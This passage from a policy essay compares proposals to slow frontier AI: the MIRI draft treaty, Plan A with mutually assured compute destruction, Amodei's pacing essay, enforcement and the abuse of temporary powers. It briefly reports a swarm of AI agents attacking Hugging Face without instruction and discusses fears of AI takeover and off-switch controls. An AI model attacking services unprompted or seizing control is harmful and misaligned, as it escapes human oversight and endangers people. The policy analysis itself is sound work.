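Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead in AI among the drawbacks of their agreement. American companies would keep their models and most of the chips, but the chips would no longer help them train better models than anyone else. A thousand H100s, which cost about $31 million at 2025 prices, can complete the largest permitted run, 10^24 FLOP, in about a month. Many companies and most governments could afford that. An American company with a million chips could serve more customers but could not train a larger model.

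So the United States would keep its lead for a while but lose the means to extend it. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that inspections could leak sensitive information, which would help China if the agreement collapsed and the race resumed.

Carlsmith worries that democracies could lose ground to authoritarian states, which might then use AI to gain power, possibly including permanent military and economic dominance. Democracies might regulate their own companies while their rivals did not. An international slowdown might give those rivals time to catch up, or they might learn how the best models work through the process of approving new ones. He thinks a slowdown regime could in principle keep everyone in the same relative position, but he would not be surprised if democracies lost some or all of their lead under most real ones. He also thinks people worried about AI safety have been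 too reluctant to admit this.

How much the lead is worth depends on whether anyone could control a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues fear that nobody could, in which case the country that built it first would gain nothing. If someone could, it would matter a great deal whether a democracy or a dictatorship controlled it. Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that nobody could, but does not think it certain enough to justify ignoring the alternative. Anthropic puts more weight on the lead, and describes the main task for America and its allies as not squandering it.

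Whether a limit fixes the ranking also depends on its form. A ceiling forbids any model above a certain level, so companies below it can catch up with those that have reached it. A speed limit restricts how fast each company may improve, so it preserves the gaps between them.

| Design | Effect on those behind | Effect on the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in one country or alliance only | Rivals elsewhere can catch up | Loses its lead if it slows for too long |
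| One cap for everyone, with a research ban (MIRI agreement) | Can match new models but not the best existing ones | Keeps its models but cannot extend its lead |
| Rising ceiling with published research (Plan A) | Can catch up if they can get enough chips | Gives up its secret methods |
| Same speed limit for every company | Stay behind | Stays ahead |
| Limits that one alliance imposes on its rivals | Fall further behind | Gains |

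The last two designs therefore give the most reason to fear a frozen ranking, while the first design and Plan A give the most reason to fear a lost lead. The MIRI agreement gives some reason to fear both.

### What everyone else would get

In MIRI's proposal, Scher and colleagues suggest encouraging countries outside the leading group to join by offering benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. They add that economic sanctions may apply where stronger incentives are needed. With this access, a hospital in Ghana could use a good existing model to read scans, and it would make little difference to patients who had trained the model.

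But access is less secure than ownership. India learned this when the United States stopped supplying fuel for the Tarapur nuclear power station, after Congress tightened its export rules in 1978. A country that ran its hospitals and tax offices on foreign AI would face the same risk. It could protect itself by keeping copies of open-weight models at home, with enough chips to run them. The agreement would be more attractive if it guaranteed both.

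Some countries want more than access to advanced AI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes that "bridge powers", countries other than the two leading ones, pool their resources to reach the frontier and perhaps pass it. They would share the cost of the first stage of training and invest in research on methods that depend less on scale. The MIRI agreement would forbid both the joint training and the research. The countries could still follow another part of the plan and sell reliable AI to industries that need to trust it.

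Plan A seems to offer followers more, because its rules should help them catch up. Suppose a company is a year behind and can keep improving at the usual pace by copying published methods. If regulators hold the leaders to half that pace, the company will catch up in two years.

Krier is skeptical and compares using a ceiling on AI to spread it with using rent control to increase the supply of housing. He argues that companies that must give away their discoveries will have less reason to make them, and that methods have become less important relative to compute since about 2018. The AI Futures Project replies that it wants to weaken the incentive to find new algorithms, since nobody can take a discovery back. It also expects AI as good as the top human experts to spread quickly enough without further encouragement.

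This answers Krier's point about incentives but not the one about compute. Plan A would make the compute problem worse in one respect. It tries to make most progress come from larger training runs rather than better methods, so a follower would need more chips each year to keep up. Members of the public could buy time in the research data centres, but the existing technology companies would still own and operate them. Krier's comparison to rent control is weaker, because rent control can discourage builders from adding homes, whereas a ceiling on the best models does not stop anyone from making more models below it.

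The catch-up argument also depends on full publication of research, which governments might drop from the plan. One of Plan A's authors wrote, in the discussion below the plan's response to Krier, that full publication is not essential to the plan and that weaker forms of transparency would be compatible with it. That may be true of the plan's safety measures, but without full publication, followers would have to discover much more for themselves, and the claim that many would reach the frontier would be harder to defend.

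Limits on open-weight models further restrict the spread of AI. Plan A would publish how a new model was trained but not its weights. If an hour on an H100 costs $2, repeating a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million even with perfect instructions, while downloading a finished model costs almost nothing. A wealthy company or a medium-sized country could afford to repeat the training. A start-up in Bangalore that can now adapt a Chinese model for its own customers would have to rent newer models from their owners or use an old one that fell further behind each year. Plan A would therefore probably increase the number of leading companies, while making those without much money more dependent on them.

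Much of the industry opposes such limits. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that Nvidia and Meta also signed, argues that start-ups and universities can build on downloadable models without training their own. The letter began with 25 companies and organisations in July and had more than 270 by 3 August, according to Tim Scott (2026) in Truthout. The signatories include investors and defence companies, and many would profit from open models. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to people who run them. The argument could still be right, since start-ups would benefit too.

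The AI Futures Project justifies the ban as a way to prevent misuse. Removing the safeguards from a finished model takes far less compute than training a new one from published code, so a criminal would gain much more from the model than from the code. The Plan A author who was willing to drop the ban accepted that terrorists would then probably engineer pandemics eventually, and hoped that better defences would prevent the worst. Making a model easier for small companies to use freely also makes it easier for terrorists to use. Governments could reduce this conflict by releasing older models once defences had improved, which would give small companies something better than the last model published before the deal.

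### The pacing proposals of September 2026

The leaders of the largest AI companies have proposed a milder slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive calls for AI companies to improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026). He gives two reasons. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build the next generation. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

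Pacing, as he uses the word, does not mean stopping training. It means taking enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm it. He proposes three steps:

- Each leading company gives independent evaluators ongoing access similar to that of its employees.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

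Anthropic committed to the first step and asked governments to require it of other leading companies. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported reactions within hours. Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier, and said in an interview released that day that OpenAI would not go public this year because it had too much safety work to do. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. AI company employees had asked for something similar in July in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that drew more than 1,300 signatures.

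Amodei says a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice companies' commercial advantage or the American lead. He thinks Chinese projects would pull ahead if the democracies slowed down on their own by more than that lead, which Raschka estimates is now about three months. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two to work on alignment, so a slowdown by the democracies alone could provide only a small part of that time. The rest would have to come from an agreement with China or from a larger lead, which might require tighter controls on chips.

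Critics suspect that the companies are trying to write their own rules. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that this was an election stunt or "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by an industry to get regulation to serve its own interests.

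Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that all his proposals benefit Anthropic. The company was winning the race when it asked everyone to slow down, and was not worried enough to delay its sale of shares. In Karpf's view, Anthropic supports regulation only when the rules would give it an advantage over competitors, for instance by making competitors adopt tests that Anthropic already uses.

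Karpf doubts that the evaluators could be independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He predicts that evaluators who earned a fifth as much for similar work would eventually apply for those jobs, while those who earned the same would depend on funders with a stake in the company. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, have legal authority. Karpf thinks a better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

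The companies have since partly met this objection. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six METR staff had employee-like access, and that Anthropic could require narrow redactions to their reports but not veto them. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. These terms make bad results harder to hide. But the companies still chose their own evaluators, and no law requires them to continue these arrangements.

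Karpf's claim that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself is too strong. Amodei asks governments to make the first step compulsory, and Anthropic had earlier called for binding audits of frontier models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Amodei also expects to be accused of seeking regulatory capture, and replies that Anthropic has supported regulation even when this drew the same accusation. His reply does not show who would gain from the rules, and the beneficiaries differ between his proposals.

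Requiring frontier companies to host evaluators would do little to protect them from competition, because smaller companies would be exempt and hosting a few experts costs very little compared with training a frontier model. An agreement among the frontier companies on how fast to improve their models is more worrying. Competitors who jointly decide to hold back a better product are normally breaking competition law, and Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support. If the agreement limited how fast each company could improve, Anthropic and OpenAI would stay ahead with official permission. A limit on how capable any model could be would let smaller rivals catch up, and would be a much greater sacrifice for the leaders.

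The same difference separates the companies' proposals from Plan A. The AI Futures Project expects Plan A to cut AI companies' profits sharply in the short run. Amodei's version would let companies keep their methods secret, and he says they need not lose their commercial advantage. These terms make it easier to get companies to agree, but they also give less to those behind them.

There is little evidence of a slowdown so far. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released eight weeks after the essay, scored above Epoch AI's earlier trend. Anthropic may have done much of the training before September, so the score does not prove that the promise was empty. The companies also have a self-interested reason to keep it. Berkowitz suggests that a voluntary slowdown may be their only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to force a pause and ban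 the most advanced AI.

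## Enforcement and the power to punish

An AI company that breaks a promise to slow down loses little more than its reputation. Governments in a slowdown regime would need stronger penalties, because a country that secretly built a superintelligence it could control might gain far more than it would lose from its rivals' disapproval. In the MIRI agreement, the penalties rise in steps from trade restrictions to air strikes. Plan A relies mainly on one enormous penalty, which the United States and China could each impose on the other.

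### From export controls to air strikes

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has roughly four steps:

1. Members refuse to sell AI chips and chipmaking machines to countries outside the agreement.
2. A member accused of a breach has to explain itself. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring or make the country give up AI hardware.
3. Members restrict trade, freeze assets, refuse visas or appeal to the UN Security Council.
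4. Members sabotage, seize or destroy the hardware.

The first step applies to every country that has not joined, whether or not it has done anything dangerous. AI chips usually last only a few years, so a country that could not replace them would soon fall behind. Non-members could still rent monitored chips in member countries, though Scher and colleagues mention cutting off that access too. Scher and colleagues are stricter about chipmaking machines, because a country could join, build up a chip industry and then leave. Even a sale of these machines between two members needs the Council's unanimous approval.

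The draft calls the fourth step "Protective Actions". Any member can take one without asking the Council first if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence or is about to. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the member must try milder measures first except in an emergency. The acting government has to announce what it is targeting and when it will stop. It may not use the action to take territory or overthrow a government. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action afterwards.

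The draft defines any unauthorised AI development above the treaty's limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, which makes this power broader than it sounds. A company that trained a customer-service model without authorisation using 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the limit, would meet the test for Protective Actions whatever its purpose. Proportionality ought to rule out bombing the company, but the government that wants to act is the first to judge what is proportionate.

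Scher and colleagues answer that deterrence is central to the agreement, and that other treaties leave the threat of force unstated. Stating the threat makes the consequences clearer and lets the draft forbid abuses. The ban on seizing territory gives other governments a specific rule to hold an aggressor to. The review is a weaker safeguard, because the United States and China could each veto a finding against its own strikes.

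Countries that never signed would not have agreed to any of this. The draft appeals to Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some international lawyers accept a right to strike first when an attack is imminent, but training an AI model is hard to describe as an armed attack. Members can promise not to punish one another for such strikes, but they cannot waive the rights of a country outside the agreement.

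### Weak states and nuclear-armed states

The precedents in the draft suggest that states without nuclear weapons would suffer the harshest penalties. Iraq, which had none, obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s, and the United States and Britain bombed it in 1998. Iran, which also had none, faced UN sanctions over its nuclear programme, then the Stuxnet cyberweapon, which destroyed many of its centrifuges in 2010, and then Israeli and American air strikes in June 2025. North Korea left the nuclear treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. It received sanctions, which Scher and colleagues concede were not enough to stop it.

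The same would probably happen with AI. If Brazil carried out a forbidden training run, the United States and China could agree that it had violated the treaty, take away its chips and organise sanctions. If Brazil continued, either of them could destroy the data centre at little risk to itself. If the United States carried out the same run, it could veto any finding against itself. The treaty would allow China to take Protective Actions, but an attack on American soil could start a nuclear war, so China's most realistic response would be to resume its own training.

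Equality before the law requires the same penalty for the same act, whoever commits it. The MIRI agreement could not meet that standard, because the United States and China would each comply because the other does, as in most arms control, while weaker countries would face punishment for violations. This would add to the inequality of the nuclear treaty, whose terms also favour the strongest states.

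Enforcement is a practical problem as well as a moral one, because the countries best able to build superintelligence are also the hardest to punish. The treaty's penalties would therefore work best against the countries least likely to violate it. Scher and colleagues partly accept this. They list secret projects by member states among the ways the agreement could fail, and rely on intelligence agencies and inspections to discourage them.

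Nuclear weapons protect a country from some enforcement measures better than others. Russia has thousands of warheads but makes no advanced AI chips, so export controls could hold it back without military force. China is harder to constrain this way because it has its own growing chip industry. The agreement could become somewhat fairer if a majority of members, or an independent panel, could declare that any country had broken the rules. Nobody could force the United States to accept the verdict, but American officials would have to defend the violation in public, and other governments would have grounds for sanctions.

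### How mutually assured compute destruction works

Plan A tries to make the two strongest countries punishable by keeping their most valuable AI equipment within each other's reach. Tom Davidson, who commented on a draft of the plan, explains the arrangement in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Mutually assured compute destruction, or MACD, would work as follows:

1. Each country keeps a reserve of chips, about as large as its stock before the deal, out of its rival's reach.
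2. The United States puts almost all its data centres in Mongolia, close to China. China puts its own in Canada, close to the United States.
3. The chips in the American data centres run only while they receive encrypted "continue" messages from China, and the Chinese ones depend on messages from the United States.
4. If China detects that the United States has broken the deal, it stops the messages and destroys the data centres. The United States can do the same to China.

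Destroying data centres would not be enough if the violator could quickly build more. The plan therefore also confines chip factories and the new robot industries to special economic zones that the rival can easily attack. Davidson points out that by the late 2030s, carrying out the threat would mean destroying most of the physical economy.

The reserves would determine which country came out ahead:

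| | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world compute in 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| Share of the protected reserves | 80% | 8% | 12% |

On Davidson's reading of the plan, the world's compute grows about 10,000-fold between 2030 and 2040. If the reserves together equal the world's compute in 2030, the United States would keep roughly 1/4,400 of its compute after a full exchange, and China about 1/25,000. China's compute would fall from more than half that of the United States to a tenth.

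*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", which can begin without a treaty. If one country makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, first by hacking and, in the extreme case, with missiles. Governments could later make this safer by building data centres in remote places and agreeing on joint off-switches.

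Under this scheme, a country that sabotages its rival keeps its own data centres unless the rival strikes back, whereas under MACD it should expect to lose them because they are already next to the rival's forces. The expected loss discourages careless use of the weapon but also makes the threat to use it less believable.

### Would anyone use it, and for what?

The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that a government might trigger MACD for reasons unrelated to dangerous AI. China might do so because its economy depended less on AI than America's. Suppose the two economies were equal in size and losing the data centres cut American output by 60% and Chinese output by 30%. China's economy would then be 75% larger than America's. An American leader who foresaw this would refuse to sign. Chinese leaders might worry that an erratic American president would have a quick and bloodless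 way to cripple their economy.

With the reserves included, China would gain in overall output but fall much further behind in compute, so whether it came out ahead would depend on what its leaders valued. Whichever country expected to lose less could also use the threat in other disputes. During a crisis over Taiwan, for example, it could delay the "continue" messages for an hour as a warning.

The United States, Russia and China can already wreck one another's economies with nuclear weapons. They don't, because the attack would kill millions of people and provoke the same in return. A message that stops some chips would kill hardly anyone directly, at least at first, so a leader might be much more willing to send it.

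The critic also notes that nuclear deterrence depends on a clear signal. Radar stations can detect a missile launch, and each side knows the other can too. Signs of a forbidden AI project would be less clear, more like the opinion of a panel of experts who often disagree. If each of two governments had a 1% chance a year of acting on a false alarm, the chance of at least one mistake in ten years would be about 18%. Nuclear warning systems make mistakes too. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false.

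A government that discovered a real violation might not have time for such caution. Davidson fears that a country could turn a secret project into superintelligence within days. The country could also copy its models and methods elsewhere before any bombing began, send troops to guard its data centres, or secretly disable the mechanism that waits for the rival's messages.

He worries most that the rival would not strike at all. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops each side from attacking. The same fear would stop China from destroying American data centres, but the plan only works if China is willing to do so. If China struck, it would lose most of its own industry, and the United States might still be ahead because of what it had already copied. Companies and citizens would lobby hard against such a loss. Nvidia has already persuaded the US government to lift export controls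 on its chips, and far more money would be at stake here.

The critic fears that governments would use MACD too readily, while Davidson fears that they would not use it when they should. Both could be right, because a government that expected to gain from the destruction might look for an excuse, and one that expected to lose would find reasons to wait, even after a real violation.

Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could decide to bomb the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more believable and remove the delay. But a false alarm would then lead directly to an attack. The proposal also contradicts the principle Trump and Xi endorsed in Shenzhen, that a human should take part in any decision to begin a major military operation.

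Governments could reduce the danger by first withholding the messages that keep the chips running, and bombing only a violator that had disabled this mechanism. Stopped chips can be restarted, so a false alarm would cost a few days of lost business rather than decades of investment. Plan A already includes the equipment for this, but the two sides would have to agree in advance to treat a stoppage as a request for an inspection and not to respond with missiles.

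An AI Futures Project author replied that even a loosely structured deal would improve on the present, which is plausible for the risk of a secret race. But leaders would compare the plan with the world they know, and the plan would add an easy, non-nuclear way to shut down a rival's whole economy. Plan A also lacks an agreed procedure for settling disputes, so leaders would have to guess when the other side might use this power.

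### Canada and Mongolia

Most of the data centres at risk would be in countries that are not party to the dispute. Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A*, counts these data centres among the benefits for other countries, but they would also be military targets. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, although both are sovereign states. He expects that countries with something to offer will bargain over access to technology, exemptions and security guarantees.

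Under Plan A, Canadians would have to let China build thousands of data centres on their land and accept that their closest ally might bomb them. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi quotes Kyle Corbitt, who cannot imagine voters agreeing to this, especially if the reason is that Canada makes a "soft target" for the United States. thezvi does not think this would be an especially hard part of the plan if the money is good enough.

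Money might well persuade many Canadians. Data centres would bring taxes and construction work, and the owners could build them far from any town. Mongolia, which has about 3.5 million people and borders only Russia and China, could hardly refuse if the great powers had already settled the matter. It would host a large part of the American economy within reach of Chinese missiles, and its government would have no say in whether China fired them.

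The hosts would also gain power that neither rival wants them to have. A Canadian government could cut the electricity to China's data centres or threaten to nationalise them. China would demand protection but could not station troops there, because the arrangement depends on the data centres being poorly defended. Davidson proposes that the United States have no military presence in or near the country that hosts its data centres. Read strictly, this proposal might raise questions about American bases in South Korea, which is about 2,000 kilometres from Mongolia's capital.

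A fairer deal would require the hosts' explicit consent, guarantee them a share of the income, and include a warning so that workers could leave. The warning would conflict with the plan's need for speed, because half an hour's notice might save the staff but would also give the violator time to copy its models.

### Davidson's dry tinder argument

Plan A needs such a drastic threat because the world's computing power keeps growing during the deal. Davidson compares the situation to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with dry wood. The deal mostly pauses improvements in AI software from about 2030, but companies keep adding chips, so compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.

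The danger if the deal breaks down is an intelligence explosion, the runaway AI research that the deal is meant to prevent. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make an explosion about five times as fast. By that estimate, an explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033 (25 times as fast) and less than a day if it broke down in 2040 (about 600 times as fast).

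Unused methods would also accumulate, because companies would publish algorithms that the Consortium forbade them to use. A country that left the deal could start using them all almost at once. Each year, more companies and countries would have enough chips to try to violate the deal.

This makes the deal less stable, because a government that suspects a rival of cheating has a reason to cheat first. It also makes a collapse of the deal more dangerous than the race the deal was meant to prevent. How much that added danger matters depends on how risky an ordinary race would be. Someone who thinks an ordinary race is 99% likely to end in extinction has little to lose from a faster one, but the deal could look like a serious mistake if the risk is closer to 10% and a chip shortage is expected to prevent an intelligence explosion.

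The chance of a collapse is significant. Alexander himself points out that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If Plan A had a 5% chance of failing each year, it would have about a 40% chance of failing within ten years. The United States would hold at least two presidential elections in that time, and each new president would have to be willing to destroy a large part of the economy to enforce a predecessor's agreement.

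The force needed to deter cheating grows with the stock of chips. In the first year, a government might need to threaten only some data centres, and could take a few weeks to examine the evidence. Ten years later, it would have to threaten factories and robots as well, and might have to decide within hours. Economic growth raises both the reward for cheating and the damage that the punishment must do. Governments would face pressure to watch one another more closely and leave less time for human judgement, even if nobody had broken a rule.

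Davidson says the AI Futures Project knows about this problem, and he thinks this is why MACD is so central to the plan. He also sees a safety benefit in relying on chips, because developers with plenty of compute have less need for efficient models whose reasoning people cannot follow. The AI Futures Project doubts that a complete shutdown would last, so it prefers a deal under which people keep getting richer.

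These are good reasons to allow some growth, but they do not show that the threat of destruction would be credible once the stock had grown 10,000-fold. Davidson leans towards first banning new chip factories and data centres while allowing slow, supervised progress in software. If the software progress proved too dangerous, governments could allow more chips later. Starting with more chips would be much harder to reverse, because it would require destroying valuable factories. The drawback of starting with software is that secret projects can copy it more easily than hardware. Davidson does not claim to know which approach is safer, and he remains sympathetic to Plan A.

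The MIRI agreement would let less capacity for rapid AI development build up than Plan A. It restricts research that would produce better methods, and to prevent stockpiling, its Executive Council can limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. But the existing chips would remain. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country could break out quickly with them, whereas if all AI chips and the factories that make them were scrapped, it might first have to spend a decade or more rebuilding. They accept the risk so that people can keep using today's AI. Their treaty would need a smaller threat of destruction than Plan A but much more control over researchers.

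### Sharing the off-switch

MACD suits a world with two leading AI powers, but Plan A aims to create more. If European companies catch up, Davidson expects that some of their data centres would have to be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States could not then stop a European project on its own. It would depend on China to destroy the data centres it could not reach, and China might join Europe instead.

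The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a proposal that builds on the work of Hendrycks and colleagues, would spread the power to punish among many countries. A new international organisation would gather most of the world's advanced compute at a few monitored sites. It could punish a minor violation by withholding the best AI models, and a serious one by reducing a country's access to compute in general. Harsher penalties would need more votes. Separately, a minority of member states, perhaps 30%, could act together to switch off the chips. A country with a strong enough military could still attack a site by itself as a last resort.

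Cryptography makes a shared switch possible. Engineers can divide a digital key among 100 countries so that using it requires any 30 of them to act together. Neither the United States nor China could then veto action against a dangerous project, as either could in MIRI's Executive Council. Countries such as Brazil and Kenya would help enforce the rules on the countries that wrote them.

But if all 193 members of the United Nations took part, the 30% needed to use the switch would be 58 countries, and the 58 least populous have less than 1% of the world's people. A rich government could try to buy their votes, or they could demand payment for leaving the chips on. A threshold above half would make this harder, but it would also let a large alliance protect a dangerous project. Votes weighted by population or wealth would return much of the power to the largest states.

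A time limit would help with this problem. Thirty percent of members could stop a suspicious project for a week, and the chips would start again unless a majority voted to extend the stop. This would give inspectors time to investigate without letting a minority shut down everyone else's hospitals and businesses for long. Letting members switch off a single site without affecting the others would also help.

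Shared switches would not stop anyone from using hidden chips, and a government could try to remove the switches from data centres on its own territory. The proposal would put the data centres in remote areas so that other countries could attack them in that case without killing many people. Only a few countries could launch such an attack, and if the violator had nuclear weapons, they would be as reluctant to attack as they are now.

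## How temporary powers could be abused or never end

Both plans describe a slowdown that ends once developers can build superintelligence safely. Until then, governments would hold new powers over chips, researchers and data centres. As governments have done before, they might use these powers for other purposes, such as pressuring political opponents, or keep them after the danger had passed.

### A phone-records law that outgrew its purpose

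After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress passed the Patriot Act. Its Section 215 let the FBI demand business records for terrorism investigations if a secret court approved. Congress set the section to expire at the end of 2005, then extended it seven times by 2011.

Meanwhile, officials stretched its meaning. From 2006 the records had to be "relevant" to an authorised investigation. That May, the court accepted the government's argument that almost all American phone records were relevant, because investigators might need to search them for a suspect's contacts. Phone companies then handed over daily lists of who had called whom and for how long. More than a dozen judges renewed the order over 30 times, after hearing only the government's side. Many members of Congress voted for the 2011 extension without knowing about the programme.

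In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked one of the orders. A federal oversight board later found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference against a threat to the United States. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never permitted the bulk collection, and Congress banned it in June. The section itself lapsed in March 2020.

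The expiry date did eventually lead to reforms, because Section 215 lapsed on 1 June 2015 and its supporters had to accept them to get a new law. Earlier deadlines had changed little because few people knew how officials were using the law.

Deadlines are weaker still when the person who holds a power can renew it. Harry Truman declared a national emergency in December 1950, during the Korean War, and it stayed in force until 1978, 25 years after the armistice. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended it and required presidents to renew any later emergency every year. Congress could at first cancel an emergency without the president's consent, but since a Supreme Court ruling in 1983 it has needed the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it more than 40 times.

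### From a 30-day order to lasting control

The Director-General's emergency power in the MIRI agreement is better designed. A change made under it lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it, and either can veto it sooner. Someone other than the Director-General must therefore act to extend a change. The draft does not stop the Director-General from making the same change again on day 31, but adding a sentence could fix that.

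The risk grows once the two governments approve a change. Suppose that after a scare they lower the number of chips anyone may own without monitoring from 16 to four. The new limit would have no expiry date. Although both governments had to approve it, either one could keep it in place by vetoing a return to 16, even if the scare turned out to be a mistake. Scher and colleagues regard this as a strength because it helps the agreement resist short-term pressure to relax the rules.

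By then the authorities would also control a resource that much of the economy needs. Members have 120 days from the start of the agreement to move every larger cluster into a declared facility, and the Technical Body can later tell them to use fewer facilities. Owners must get its approval and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. These rules make secret training harder, but they also give national officials influence over any business that relies on AI. A government could punish a newspaper without banning it, by having inspectors find fault with the data centre that serves it.

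Scher and colleagues mention an even stronger control, which they left out of the draft, where chips would stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences. That would discourage countries from leaving the agreement, but every hospital and company that used the chips would depend on the same governments' continued approval.

Officials can keep temporary powers too long, and they can also extend them to cover more people. Alexander acknowledges this problem in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, which distinguishes the direct burden of a ban from the powers officials gain by enforcing it. The American ban on cocaine, for example, led to no-knock raids, stop-and-frisk searches and drug-sniffing dogs at airports. Chips are much easier to control at the source than cocaine, but if smuggling became common, police would have a reason to search offices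 and homes that the original rules did not cover.

### The substitution argument

The most general argument that a slowdown would drift towards abuse comes from Thane, a commenter on the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* Thane argues that for any Plan X that manages the risks of AI while keeping power spread out, there is a Plan X* that differs only in concentrating power in whoever carries it out. In Thane's view, governments and companies asked to implement Plan X would always be better off implementing Plan X* instead.

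One such pair is Plan A with and without zero data retention (ZDR), its privacy rule for some AI use. Plan A predicts that China would want the deal because it would otherwise lose power to the United States. Thane asks why China would then insist on the version that protects users' privacy. Without ZDR, both governments would also learn more about their citizens.

Thane compares the hope that rivalry will protect the public to some people's hope that, if several hostile superintelligences emerged, at least one would ally itself with humanity. Thane replies that those who hold power could bargain with one another and leave everyone else powerless.

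A government won't always drop a protection, because it may lose more than it gains if others find out. Suppose it gains G from dropping the protection and loses L if discovered, which happens with probability p. It does better to keep the protection whenever p × L is greater than G. A loss slightly larger than the gain is enough to deter it if discovery is certain, but the loss must be more than ten times the gain if the chance of discovery is only 10%.

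Violations of some of Plan A's protections would be much easier to detect than others. Scientists around the world would notice within days if a government stopped publishing research, but probably nobody outside the government would know if it secretly kept copies of conversations it had promised not to store. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan has elaborate arrangements to stop countries from leaving the compute deal but none to make them follow the privacy rules, which they could drop without affecting the rest of the plan.

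### What could hold governments to the original plan

Rival states would themselves enforce the parts of the deal they need. If the United States stopped sharing its research with China, China would suspect a secret project and threaten to end the deal. It would have much less reason to object if the United States kept sharing the research with China but closed the archive to the public. Chinese leaders might even prefer that, since they could then do the same.

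Companies could help if they made money by protecting their customers. One commenter in the same discussion expects AI companies under Plan A to compete on privacy, since they could not compete much on capability. European governments would want to use a European company's AI for state secrets, so they would set up audits to make sure no other government was listening. Ordinary customers could then use the same service. The critic doubts that governments would open such a service to foreign citizens, and trusts start-ups that run open-weight models more.

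The critic also compares open-weight models to strong encryption, which helps even people who don't use it. If enough people use a private service, the government cannot treat its users as suspects, and everyone else can switch to it if they need to. Plan A would weaken this protection by banning new open-weight models. Companies would also be less able to resist the government, because a company that defied it might lose the permits it needed for its chips.

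A secret order to copy AI traffic would resemble the US orders for bulk phone records, which no phone company challenged during that programme's first seven years. Those orders were also secret, and they placed little burden on the companies. Companies do sometimes fight governments in court. When Truman seized US steel mills in April 1952, the owners sued immediately and the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months, but that seizure was public and threatened the owners' control of their business.

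Citizens could also sue. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines the grounds on which Americans could challenge a licensing system for AI models or a scheme to classify AI research, including freedom of speech and administrative law. It treats lawsuits as a risk that lawmakers should reduce, but they would also let a researcher fight an abusive decision. However, courts usually require people to show that a policy has harmed them. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to another surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government was watching them. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, so they would not protect people from abuses by the Chinese government.

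Thane accepts that voters could in theory insist on the protections, but is very pessimistic because voters usually have to choose the least bad candidate. They also need to know what is happening, as the phone-records case shows. The protections most likely to last are therefore those whose removal would be obvious and would hurt someone powerful. Publishing research meets the first condition and partly meets the second, while the privacy of ordinary users meets neither.

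### The reply that every plan could drift

One of Plan A's authors at the AI Futures Project accepted a critic's point that the United States and China might start with Plan A and then switch to a more authoritarian version. But the author asked whether that wasn't also an argument against the other plans, and whether the critic had any proposal for stopping governments from becoming authoritarian.

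This is a fair answer to anyone who uses the substitution argument to defend an unregulated race, which has no firm protection against such a government either. But it does not show that the drift is equally likely or easy under every plan. A plan that installs monitoring equipment in every large data centre leaves a government with fewer steps to take. Krier makes a related objection, quoted in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. He thinks Plan A's verification system is designed to detect countries that cheat, not officials who abuse it.

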